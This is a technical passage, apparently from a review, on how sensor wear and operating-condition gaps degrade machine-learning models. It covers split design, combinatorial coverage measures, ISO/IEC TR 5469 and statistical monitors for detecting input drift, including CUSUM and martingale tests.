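A random split gives the training and test sets the same mixture of sensor conditions (s in the formula x = m(z, s)), so the test measures how well the model handles new gas samples from sensors in conditions it was trained on. A split by time trains the model on earlier conditions and tests it on later ones, as happens when the model is in use.

In the 36-month data, a random split mainly makes the task too easy. In the wind-tunnel data, it also lets a model score well by recognizing when a sample was recorded instead of which gas it contains, because each gas was recorded in its own period. Splitting by time would not be enough to fix this. If ethylene occurs only in March, a split before March leaves no ethylene to train on, and a split at the end of March leaves none to test.

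Dennler and colleagues therefore recommend releasing the gases in random order. Where that is impractical, experimenters should record several separate series of each gas, so that the training and test series can come from different times. They should also measure a reference gas at short intervals to observe the drift directly.

### Breath tests over 13 weeks

Testing a model on data collected later than its training data measures the effect of everything that changed between the two periods, not just sensor ageing. In *Breath-Dx*, Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues (2026) collected breath samples from 1,234 people at two Moscow clinics over 13 weeks and analysed them all with one device containing 17 gas sensors. They trained models to recognize eight diseases and to identify healthy people.

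Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For each condition below, the figures compare a random split of the data with a split by week for a single model.

| Condition | Random split | Split by week |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.831 | 0.767 |
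| Lung cancer | 0.812 | 0.746 |
| Hepatitis B or C | 0.751 | 0.698 |
| Healthy | 0.674 | 0.600 |

The sensors drifted enough for a model to estimate the day of a recording from their readings alone, with a typical error of two to three days over 71 days. Poddiakov and colleagues trained the model on the full dataset and don't mention holding any recordings back, so the error on new recordings could be larger. The model relied mostly on the sensors' baselines, as in the wind tunnel.

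The losses in the table reflect week-to-week changes in the patients as well as sensor drift. For example, the last two weeks of data came from a tuberculosis institute that enrolled only tuberculosis patients and healthy people, so a model trained on other weeks was tested on a different mix of diseases as well as older sensors.

The test was also easier than real service in one respect. The lung cancer test recordings came from weeks 8 to 10, while the training data included both earlier and later weeks. In a clinic, a model has to work on recordings made after all of its training data. Thirteen weeks is a short time in the life of a medical device, so a loss of 0.05 to 0.07 over that period is not reassuring.

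### Cameras

*VALISENS* (Wan, Keen and colleagues, 2025) describes a German project of the same name in which cars and roadside sensors share what they detect. No comparable record exists for the project's cameras, but the researchers tested an object detector on the road with the camera lens in three conditions. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), the measure used in the fruit experiments.

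| Lens | Samples | mAP | Type of condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 0.65 | Normal |
| Broken | 50 | 0.54 | Lasting damage |
| Partly covered by a leaf | 51 | 0.28 | Temporary impairment |

A leaf on the lens reduced detection far more than a broken lens did, even though anyone can remove a leaf, so how long a fault lasts is a poor guide to how much it reduces accuracy. Wan and colleagues describe these results as a steady decline in detection as the sensor's condition gets worse, but a leaf on the lens is not a later stage of a broken lens. With only 50 or 60 samples per condition, a difference of 0.11 could also be partly due to which scenes the camera happened to record.

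None of the three conditions was gradual wear. A broken lens would count as sensor wear if age or use had caused the break, but the researchers created these conditions deliberately. The result gives some idea of how much accuracy a model loses when a lens suddenly breaks, but it can't be scaled down to estimate the effect of five years of fine scratches.

The project tested separately for gradual ageing by repeatedly heating and cooling cameras to imitate years of use. This thermal cycling followed LV124, a test standard of German carmakers. The researchers found no significant gradual loss of sharpness and no significant change in calibration, so they designed their fault monitor to look for blocked lenses and damaged image sensors instead.

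The thermal test results are mildly encouraging, but Wan and colleagues call the tests initial and give no measurements. The tests also leave out grit, sunlight and the vibration of a moving car, and the team cites earlier work in which camera optics lost sharpness or calibration. The work does not measure how much accuracy a detector loses as its camera slowly ages, and the thermal tests are too weak to show that it loses none.

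### City air and factories

Field data are more realistic than laboratory recordings, but they make it harder to tell what caused a change. *Meta-LSQ* describes a low-cost pollution monitor whose conversion curve changed from week to week during its year outdoors. A model fitted in January could be inaccurate by July because the sensor had aged, the air was warmer, or both.

A second year in the same place would let engineers compare one July with the next. They could also take a newer sensor of the same type that is past its first unstable months and put it beside the old one. Both would be exposed to the same air and weather, so any growing difference between them would be a better measure of wear than either sensor's error.

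The evidence for manufacturing is weaker than it appears because two studies framed around industry use laboratory data. Jourdan and colleagues use 36-month gas data from a laboratory at the University of California San Diego, although they present their study as a test of reliability in factories and list many reasons why factory data change, including worn tools, new materials and different operators. The sensors sat in a 60-millilitre test chamber, but Schaller and colleagues describe the same dataset as coming from a real industrial environment. Because both studies analyse the same sensors, their agreement is no evidence that a vibration gauge on a production line would lose accuracy at a similar rate.

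### Artificial drift

Natural ageing takes years, so researchers often imitate it by altering recordings. Besides testing on the 36-month data, Dong and colleagues simulated an array of 36 sensors responding to five gases. They applied four kinds of change: gradual drift, random drift, the failure of individual sensors, and a sudden shift. In a simulation like this, researchers know exactly what changed and can test one cause at a time.

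Schaller and colleagues avoided synthetic drift because they consider it too uniform and predictable. A model can learn to reverse a change that follows a simple rule, and its score then overstates how well it would cope with real sensors. They argue this without having compared the two kinds of drift, but there is good reason to believe it when the artificial change is random noise.

Averaging over many sensors cancels much of their independent noise, but it does not reduce an error they share because they have aged together. A model could therefore pass the noise test comfortably and still fail after a few years of ordinary ageing.

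Simulated gradual drift is closer to real ageing, though simple versions make every sensor drift smoothly regardless of what it measures. In the wind tunnel, the sensors that probably received the most gas drifted most, and readings jumped abruptly between series. Real ageing can also slow a sensor's response or weaken its reaction to one gas more than another, and adding a number to old readings reproduces neither effect.

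Artificial drift would be more convincing if it were based on measurements of worn sensors. Engineers could remove a few sensors after five years of service, measure how their gain, offset and response time have changed, and apply those changes to recordings from new sensors. Without such measurements, artificial drift is a poor basis for predicting how much accuracy a model will lose by a given age.

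## Which operating conditions are missing from the training data?

Developers can find some gaps before deployment by listing the conditions a system will operate in and checking which appear in the training data. They also need to check combinations of conditions, because a training set may contain many night images and many images from old cameras but none from an old camera at night.

### Counting combinations

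The usual method describes the operating conditions as factors, each with a short list of values. For a car's camera, they might be:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night |
| Road surface | dry, wet, snowy |
| Sensor age | under 2 years, 2 to 5 years, over 5 years |
| Contamination | clean, light, heavy |
| Road type | motorway, town, country |

Sensor age is continuous, so developers have to divide it into ranges. They then tag every image with its five values and count how often each combination occurs.

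There are 3⁵ = 243 ways to choose one value for every factor. Engineers often count pairs instead. Five factors give ten choices of two factors, and each choice allows 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so there are 90 possible pairs. Every image contains ten of them. For combinations of t factors, the combinatorial coverage of a data set is

coverage = combinations of t values in the data / all valid combinations of t values

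If every training image came from a camera less than two years old, the data would lack every pair that includes either of the other two age ranges. That is 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 pairs, so coverage could not exceed 66/90, or 73%, however many images the data contained.

The idea of checking combinations of conditions comes from software testing, where most faults involve only two, three or four interacting components, according to *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023). Some road accidents seem to have similar causes. In *Assured Autonomy*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn mentions a camera that failed to recognize a white truck against a bright sky. White trucks and bright skies are both common, so counting each separately would not have revealed the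 problem.

Missing pairs can also lead a model to learn the wrong pattern. The slides *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) describe a classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but detected snow instead. Its training images lacked huskies in snow and wolves in towns.

A few well-chosen examples can contain most pairs of settings. In Kuhn's case with four on/off factors, four tests contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs (79%) but only 4 of the 16 full combinations.

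### Comparing training data with service data

Some combinations are possible but never occur where the system works. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed comparing two data sets with each other instead of with everything possible. Their measure, set-difference combinatorial coverage, is

combinations in the service data but not in the training data / combinations in the service data

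The measure is the fraction of condition pairs seen in service that are missing from the training data. It is 0 if the training data contain every such pair and 1 if they contain none. Suppose 90 pairs are possible, 84 occur in the service data, and 6 of those 84 are missing from the training data. The measure is then 6/84, or 7.1%. The other six possible pairs never occur in service, so nobody needs to collect images of them.

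Developers can also calculate the share of training combinations that are absent from service. If the training data contain the remaining 78 service pairs plus 2 that never occur in service, this share is 2/80, or 2.5%. It probably matters less, since unnecessary training examples shouldn't cause errors.

Neither version accounts for how often a combination occurs. The six missing pairs might occur once a year or every evening. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) compared two training sets of handwritten digits against the same 30,000 test images. The measure was almost the same for both, at 7.8% and 7.0%, but 1,337 images contained a combination missing from the first training set and only 232 contained one missing from the second. Developers should therefore also measure the share of inputs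 that contain a missing combination.

The measure can also miss sensor wear, because it requires service data. Before launch, this data might come from a few months of trial drives with new cameras, and the measure could then stay at zero until the fleet had aged. To find this gap earlier, developers have to add the combinations they expect by hand or record trial drives with cameras taken from older cars.

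### Does the measure predict accuracy?

The 2021 team tested the measure on satellite images of California, using models that decide whether an image contains an aeroplane. Kuhn reports that 21,151 images came from the south of the state and 10,849 from the north, described by twelve factors with three ranges each. Kuhn also reports that a model trained on the southern images lost accuracy on the northern ones, but a model trained on the northern images kept its accuracy on the southern ones, despite having only about half as much training data.

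The measure fits this result. Of the pairs in the northern images, 12% were absent from the southern images, while only 2% of the southern pairs were absent from the northern ones. But the experiment compares only two transfers, so a random ranking would have been correct half the time.

Cody and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network on 9,000 upright images, then tested it on images rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and which of 25 regions it falls into. To assign the region, a second network compresses the image and a program reduces the result to two numbers, which determine the region.

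| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs absent from training | Training pairs absent from test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

The share of test pairs absent from training, the measure a developer would naturally use, hardly tracked the loss of accuracy. It was 7% both at 15 degrees, where the network was nearly always right, and at 75 degrees, where it was nearly always wrong. The share of training pairs absent from the test data rose steadily, probably because the rotated images moved out of some regions that upright digits occupy. If so, this second measure would be a sign that the inputs had changed, but developers could not use it to decide which examples to add.

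Missing pairs were more useful for picking out difficult images. At 45 degrees, the network recognized 49% of the images whose pairs had all occurred in training and 18% of those with a missing pair. At 90 degrees, it recognized 21% and 9%. But more than two thirds of the images at 90 degrees had no missing pairs, and these accounted for roughly two thirds of the network's errors there.

Cody and Freeman looked for a more general link in six small public data sets, on subjects such as wine, yeast and breast cancer. They used the reverse measure because it had shown a stronger link with errors in their first tests. For nearly every data set and classifier, the measure differed between the items classified correctly and those classified wrongly. But group size could also cause this difference, which weakens the evidence for a link. A good classifier makes few errors, and a small group of items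 contains fewer combinations than a large one, whatever the items are like. The difference was also bigger for more accurate classifiers, as expected if group size were the cause.

A combination that occurs in the training data may still be too rare to affect the model. In ordinary software, one test of a faulty combination is often enough to expose the fault, but Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that models learn from repeated examples. In a pilot study on one data set, they measured how evenly the training data covered different combinations. Uneven data sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, so an even spread is not a safe target in itself. Adding more data did not always help.

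Some gaps also matter more than others. In their slides, Lanus and colleagues describe an experiment on RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft, in which the team systematically included or excluded the values of one factor at a time. Gaps in the type of landscape and the hour of day clearly affected detection. Gaps in the viewing angle had no detectable effect, and the evidence for an effect of season was borderline. Experiments like this can help a developer decide which missing images to collect first.

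Collecting only the missing combinations may be a mistake. When Cody and colleagues fine-tuned the digit network only on images with missing pairs, its accuracy on rotated digits did not improve. Mixing such images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Drawing extra images from the surrounding regions, rather than only those with missing pairs, did help. But the slides cite a 2021 study in which a few images chosen by set difference worked better than the same number chosen at random, so the result probably depends on the task and the factors.

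NIST (2021) describes measures of this kind as research tools and says that later work would have to determine their value for assurance. Experiments since then support using them to look for gaps in the training data, but not to predict a model's accuracy.

### Situation coverage for worn cameras

A developer who wants to count worn cameras has to decide what "worn" includes. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a method for listing the ways in which a car's camera can degrade. It builds on a list of thirty causes by Li and colleagues and sorts them into five groups:

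| Group | Examples | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between units | misaligned lens, impure glass | 72 |
| Change over time | ageing electronics, degraded lens, vibrating mount, pollutants inside | 36 |
| Usage | scratches, obstructions, displaced sensor | 108 |
| Environment | low light, extreme temperature, saturated pixels | 12 |
| System interactions | distortion by the windscreen, unstable power supply | 24 |

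Sensor wear falls into two of these groups, because ageing electronics count as change over time and scratches count as usage. The usage group also includes obstructions, which are temporary impairments if somebody can remove them.

The method has three stages. Experts select the causes that matter for the model's task and define a few states for each. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. They leave out causes that only slow the camera or make it drop frames, because these don't change what a single image shows. They also note which causes depend on each other, such as scratches and obstructions, which often occur together.

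A program then lists every combination of states within a group and removes those that contradict the dependencies. Each remaining combination is a situation. The usage group has six causes and 144 combinations, of which 108 remain.

In the last stage, each situation becomes part of a safety requirement, such as that the system must detect pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away under the conditions in that row. Shahbeigi and colleagues use the rows to write requirements, but a developer could also use them to check a data set. If all the training images came from new cameras in perfect condition, they would cover only one of the 36 rows for change over time.

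The 252 rows combine causes only within a group. No row includes both a scratched lens and low light, although a scratch that is harmless by day may scatter light from oncoming headlamps at night. Combining all five groups would give about 80 million situations, which is too many to write requirements for. Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that they need a way to choose the most critical ones.

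The states are also hard to define before testing. Deciding whether a detector can tolerate a scratch requires knowing how the detector performs with that scratch, which is part of what the developer wants to find out. The paper is a proposal without experiments, and its expert judgments are illustrative. It also leaves out unusual cases such as reflections that create ghost objects.

### Coverage in learned features

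Developers can list fewer conditions by hand if they use the features that a network computes from each image. They can divide the range of these features into regions and look for regions that contain service images but few or no training images, which can reveal differences that nobody thought to list.

In the digit experiment, Cody and colleagues found no link between coverage and errors when they left the 25 regions out as a factor, because turning a digit on its side changes neither its loops nor the amount of ink. The regions alone were not enough either. When the researchers counted every image in a region as uncovered if any image there had a missing pair, the difference in accuracy became much smaller, and at 75 and 90 degrees the images counted as covered did slightly worse.

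Features can miss a condition because networks discard information that doesn't help with their training task. If all the training images came from clean new lenses, a feature for haze would not have helped the network with its task, so a hazy image may end up in the same region of feature space as a clear one. An image of a pedestrian hidden by haze may then fall among thousands of training images of empty roads, and coverage would look good even though the model is about to miss the pedestrian. Using features from a different network, trained on a wider range of images, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

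Features that separate the possible answers more clearly can help. Cody and Freeman tried three methods of learning such features. Compared with the original data, the best method widened the gap in coverage between right and wrong answers in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no difference in 5 and narrowed it in 3. However, the methods learned from all the data, including the test labels, and a developer would not have labels for new service data.

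Other researchers measure neuron coverage, which counts the internal units of a network that respond during testing. According to Cody and colleagues, Li and colleagues objected in 2019 that most possible patterns of activity correspond to artificial inputs, and found no link in early experiments between neuron coverage and errors on natural images. Cody and colleagues consider their own digit results a rebuttal, but they measured coverage of the data, not the network's units, so their results don't show that neuron coverage works.

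### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 asks for

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 is an international technical report on AI in safety functions, such as a system that stops a machine when somebody comes too close. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Clause 9.3.3 starts from a hazard and risk analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong and how serious it would be. It then sets four criteria for the data:

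- Every safety-relevant scenario in the analysis has corresponding data.
- For each risk, the test data include all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it.
- For each of those situations, the test data are large and varied enough to cover the possible states of the system.
- The results stay stable under variations that a person would regard as the same case.

For the second criterion, the report suggests combinatorial testing to check whether the data lean towards particular situations. If they do, developers can restore the balance by collecting or simulating more data, or by removing some of the existing data. The clause leaves developers to decide, based on the level of safety required, whether to count pairs or larger combinations and how much coverage is enough.

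The approach also depends on the hazard analysis. If nobody recognized a hazy lens as a hazard, the first criterion requires no images taken through one.

Clause 8.4.2, on changes in the environment, defines data drift as operating inputs departing from the training distribution in a way that worsens performance. It gives seasonal change and different lighting as examples. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the output. The clause's example is a model that classifies whether an operator is far enough from a machine. If the machine later runs faster, the same distance may no longer be safe.

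The clause's examples of data drift include a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, which can add a fixed amount to every reading. If the new readings look like ordinary readings from the old sensor, this is concept shift, and more training data from the old sensor would not correct it. According to the clause, a model may be able to estimate a correction from its inputs when retraining isn't feasible. The clause also says developers should look for sources of data drift during risk analysis, but its examples don't include a sensor that changes gradually with age.

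Nemko, a certification company, notes that a technical report offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements. The 2024 report's successor, a series of technical specifications numbered ISO/IEC TS 22440, will include a part that sets requirements. The series was still in development in spring 2026, when the comment period closed for the draft of Part 3, on examples of application. In August 2026, the British standards body still listed the 2024 report as current.

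### Gaps that a count cannot show

A developer can achieve 100% coverage of the listed factors and still miss the one that causes a failure. In the digit experiment, for example, only rotation had changed, and three of the four factors did not capture it. One way to find missing factors is to look for what real failures have in common that isn't on the list.

A listed factor can also be too crude. If the last age range is "over 5 years", twelve-year-old cameras count as covered even if the only images in that range come from six-year-old ones. Age may also be a poor choice of factor, because sensors wear at different rates. Blur or sensitivity would be better where engineers can measure it.

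The number of combinations grows quickly with more factors and finer ranges. With 20 factors of three values each, there are 1,710 pairs, 30,780 three-way combinations and about 3.5 billion full combinations. Checking every pair is manageable, but it misses failures that need three conditions at once. Kuhn mentions a case in which sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of rain, the direction of the sun and the angle of the car.

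The European Union Aviation Safety Agency requires a system to be tested across all its intended operating conditions, not just pairs of conditions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) try to meet this requirement in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. Their example is a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They describe its operating conditions with five factors, divided into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 values, which gives about 55 million combinations. Their 1.97 million recorded states could cover at most 3.6% of these.

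To make the task smaller, the method gives two of the factors a single value each. This leaves 192,000 combinations but hides any gap in those two factors. The method also uses physics to remove irrelevant cases. For example, two aircraft that are seconds from their closest approach can collide only if the difference in their heights is small. The method reduces the space to be tested by roughly 60% and lists the combinations that still lack a test. The saving is modest, since adding one more factor with three values would cancel it.

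Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered if it contains at least one test case. They describe coverage as necessary for correct behaviour but not sufficient, because a test can reach a faulty part of a system without triggering the fault.

A combination may also be present in the data but simulated wrongly. If simulated laser pulses pass straight through snow, the snow still counts as covered. Developers can see where coverage relies on simulation by adding the source of each example, real or simulated, as another factor. Counting pairs of factors will then show whether the data include any real snow. Checking for real snow at night requires counting combinations of three factors (weather, time of day and source).

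## How can a running system detect that its inputs have changed?

Developers can't list every condition in advance, so a running system also needs a way to detect new ones. The usual approach is to store a sample of normal inputs, called reference data, and test whether recent inputs could plausibly have come from the same source. Most of these tests don't require the correct outputs, which are rarely available while the system is running.

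Tests for change compare groups of inputs, because a single odd image can also turn up under normal conditions. *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for the data-checking library DataEval, treats spotting a single unusual input as a separate task. It recommends doing both kinds of check, since a batch can look normal overall and still contain a few inputs that the model will get wrong.

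### One reading at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of a single quantity, such as temperature. For every value x, a program works out what share of each sample is at or below x. The result is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

If 30% of the reference readings are at or below 70 degrees and 45% of the new ones are, D is at least 0.15. Two samples from the same source also differ a little by chance, so engineers compare D with a threshold. As *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the threshold for large samples doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so the same formula works for temperature and for brightness. With n readings in each sample, D exceeds

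1.36 × √(2/n)

only about 5% of the time if nothing has changed. For 100 readings in each, the threshold is 0.19.

The test can detect faults that a range check would miss. The worn thermometer in the temperature-alarm example gives a D of 0.1, which is slightly above the threshold for two samples of 400 readings each.

DataEval notes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is more sensitive to changes in the middle of the distribution than in the tails. If wear doubles a sensor's noise without moving its average, and the noise is bell-shaped, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is about 0.16. A test with 100 readings in each sample could easily miss that. DataEval recommends the Cramér–von Mises test for gradual sensor ageing, which adds up the squared gaps over all the readings instead of taking the largest.

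Another problem is that testing many readings at once produces more false alarms. If engineers test all 128 numbers from the 36-month gas recordings at the 5% level, they should expect about six false alarms per check. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 128, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% but makes small changes harder to detect.

### Many readings at once

If a loose mount makes two vibration gauges shake together, their readings will rise and fall together. Each gauge may still produce the same range of readings as before, so testing each one separately can miss the change.

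Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it treats all the readings from one moment as a single point. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

MMD² = average k within the reference data + average k within the new data − 2 × average k between them

If nothing has changed, a new point is about as similar to the reference points as to other new points, and MMD² is close to zero. For example, with one reading per point and σ = 1, suppose the reference readings are 0 and 1 and the new readings are 2 and 3. The similarity within each pair is 0.607 and the average similarity between the pairs is 0.222, so MMD² is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77.

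To test whether an MMD value is too high to be due to chance, a program pools the two samples, splits the pooled data at random many times and recalculates MMD for each split. It reports a change if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as high as the original.

With enough data, MMD with this score can detect any kind of difference, but somebody has to choose σ. If σ is far too small, no two points count as similar, and if it is far too large, they all do. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 1,000 points require about two million similarity scores, and two samples of 10,000 require about 200 million. MMD returns a single number, which doesn't show which sensor has changed.

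### A classifier that tells old data from new

Engineers can also label every reference input "old" and every recent input "new", train a classifier on half of them and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. With n held-out inputs, half of them new, its accuracy is

(accuracy − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

standard errors above chance. If it gets 120 out of 200 right, that is 2.8 standard errors, and guessing would do as well only about 0.3% of the time. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses a calculation of this kind. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) instead shuffles the labels repeatedly to see how high the accuracy gets by luck.

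According to DataEval, this method can find subtle combinations of changes that the other tests miss. It is slower, because each check involves training several classifiers. A low score could mean that nothing has changed, or that the classifier had too little data to learn the difference. A high score may have a trivial cause. For example, if the camera prints the date in a corner of each image, the classifier can use it to be right every time.

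### The model's own outputs

The previous tests can raise an alarm over changes that make no difference to the model. One way to avoid this is to monitor the model's confidence. If a classifier gives answer i a share pᵢ, its uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If a model assigns probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% to three possible answers, the entropy is 0.11. With probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, it is 1.08. A program can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare recent entropies with those from the reference data. This won't trigger an alarm when a change in lighting leaves the model as sure as before, but it will also miss a change that makes the model confidently wrong, as haze on a lens can.

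Another method, black box shift detection, counts how often the model gives each answer and uses its known error rates to estimate how often each answer is right. For the cracked pump bearings, let π be the true share of cracked bearings, h the share of those that the model flags, and f the share of sound bearings that it flags by mistake. Then

share flagged = hπ + f(1 − π)

Suppose a model flags 90% of cracked bearings (h) and 2% of sound ones (f). If it starts flagging 10.8% of all bearings, the formula gives a cracked share (π) of 10%. The formula assumes label shift, so h and f must stay the same. If π is still 1% but a worn vibration gauge has raised f to 10%, the model also flags 10.8% of bearings. The formula would still give 10%, ten times the real share.

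### How often the tests miss a change

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared many of these methods in *Failing Loudly* (2019). *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeats part of that work with MMD and two versions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and its detection rates differ from the originals by three to five percentage points on average.

The results depend heavily on the type of change. When both the images and the mix of classes changed, all three tests detected every case on handwritten digits, but only about 60% of cases on small colour photographs, even with 1,000 new images. Removing some of the classes was harder to detect. MMD detected it in 60% of the digit cases and 27% of the photograph cases, compared with at most 27% and 13% for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests.

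These were artificial changes to small images, so the percentages don't apply to worn cameras. But the results show that a monitor can fail to detect a substantial change.

### Reference data that hide wear

Suppose a sensor's readings have a standard deviation of 1, and wear raises their average by 0.01 a day. Once a week, an engineer compares 100 new readings with 100 from the week before. The true average has moved by 0.07, but the standard error of the difference is √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14. A test at the 5% level will flag a change this small only about 8% of the time. Over a year, the test will raise about four alarms, compared with two or three if the sensor were not drifting.

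By the end of the year, the average has moved by 3.65, but the weekly comparison still shows a difference of only 0.07. Continually updating the reference data can therefore hide wear for as long as the sensor lasts. If the engineer instead compares the latest readings with 100 readings from 100 days earlier, the difference is about 1, or seven standard errors. Larger weekly samples also help, but the engineer would need about 3,200 readings a week to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.07.

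KSWIN, a standard detector from 2020, compares the newest readings in a moving window with older ones from the same window. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a version that compares the window with a frozen reference instead. This prevents the reference from drifting, but the system needs an initial calibration period to collect the reference data.

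If engineers collected a frozen reference in January, every July will look like a shift. They can reduce this effect by comparing July with the previous July, or by comparing only readings taken at similar temperatures. The timing of the calibration period also matters because a new gas sensor can take weeks or months to settle.

Simulated training data are a poor reference for detecting sensor wear. Real images will differ from simulated ones from the first day, so the alarm may go off immediately and stay on while the camera ages. Engineers would also need a second reference set of early real images from that camera.

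### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If engineers run an independent test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

Daily tests at the 1% level have about a 97% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. If the engineers know how many tests they will run, they can limit the total chance of a false alarm to 5% by dividing that 5% among the tests. But a car's monitor may have to run for fifteen years or more, and each test would then be so strict that it missed most real changes.

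Very large samples also produce unwanted alarms because they make tiny differences statistically significant. To limit this, one of DataEval's tests treats any batch of more than 75 inputs as if it had 75. For those batches, the test reports only shifts of about 0.2 standard deviations or more.

### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum is a method from industrial quality control that adds up small deviations over time instead of testing each sample separately. Let μ₀ be the average reading when the sensor was new, and let x̄ₜ be the average in week t. The sum starts at zero, and each week a program calculates

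Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + x̄ₜ − μ₀ − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up, and the program raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. For the drifting sensor, the weekly average of 100 readings has a standard error of 0.1. Common choices are half a standard error for k and five standard errors for h, or 0.05 and 0.5 here. Ignoring noise, the sum grows to 0.02, 0.11, 0.27, 0.50 and 0.80, so the alarm sounds in the fifth week.

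If the sensor doesn't drift, these settings give a false alarm about once every 900 weeks on average, assuming the weekly averages are independent and follow a bell curve. To detect falling readings as well, the engineers would need a second sum, which would double the rate of false alarms.

The method depends on an accurate μ₀. If engineers estimate it from only 100 readings, the estimate could easily be 0.1 too low. The sum would then rise by 0.05 every week and cause a false alarm after about ten weeks. Even with an accurate μ₀, a cumulative sum only limits how often false alarms occur, and it will eventually raise one if it runs long enough.

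### Martingales

A martingale can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It works like the betting test for synthetic data sets, except that the program bets that new inputs differ from old ones. The stake again starts at 1, and the odds are fair.

Conformal martingales, which Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced in 2003, base each bet on how unusual the newest input is. The program calculates p, the share of all inputs so far that are at least as unusual as the newest one. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One fair bet multiplies the stake by 1/(2√p). An input in the most unusual 1% then multiplies the stake by at least 5, while the most ordinary input halves it. Three such unusual inputs in a row would raise the stake from 1 to at least 125.

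Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, use a different bet. Their program pairs each new input with a random one from the stored reference data, and a small neural network predicts which of the two is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network will be right half of the time, however it was trained. After n predictions, of which Sₙ were correct, the stake is

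Mₙ = e^(Sₙ) / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ

Each correct prediction multiplies the stake by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. The two multipliers average 1, so the bet is fair. The network also retrains on each new input, so it can learn to recognize changes that didn't exist before deployment.

The program raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100. If nothing has changed, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 100, however long the program runs. This limit holds because the bets are fair. If 1,000 monitors run on unchanged systems, and each stops if its stake reaches 100, the stakes still average 1, which makes 1,000 in total. So on average, no more than ten of the monitors can hold 100.

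The 1% limit holds only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the inputs is equally likely. Successive frames from one drive break this condition because they resemble each other, so Luo and colleagues use one image per trip. A change of season also breaks it, and the resulting alarm is technically correct even if the sensor is fine. The limit applies to each monitor separately, so in a fleet of 1,000 cars with one monitor each, up to ten false alarms would be normal. It does not cover changes that a monitor misses.

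### Tests on a taxiing aircraft

Luo and colleagues tested their monitor in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator with realistic graphics. A simulated aircraft taxied along a runway, steering with a network that used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line. The monitor received one random image from each taxi run. In one test, the scene gradually darkened from afternoon to night. In another, the camera pointed in a slightly different direction, as if something had knocked it.

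*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* added a test in which image noise grew to imitate a degrading sensor, although the appendix also describes the effect as blur. The paper also tested the aircraft at a different airport. The table gives the average number of runs before an alarm, with each average taken from 100 trials.

| Change | Recency monitor | Conformal martingale |
|---|---|---|
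| Darkening scene | 14.45 | 161.18 |
| Displaced camera | 21.8 | not tested |
| Growing image noise | 14.92 | 38.10 |
| New airport | 21.73 | 62.80 |

The recency monitor never missed a change. The conformal martingale missed the darkening scene in 34 of the 100 trials, though a version that used features from a trained network missed it once and took 37.44 runs on average to detect it. The recency monitor raised two false alarms in 300 trials with no change (0.67%), within the 1% limit. It raised none in 100 further trials with the camera in its normal position, or in the later study's trials without a change.

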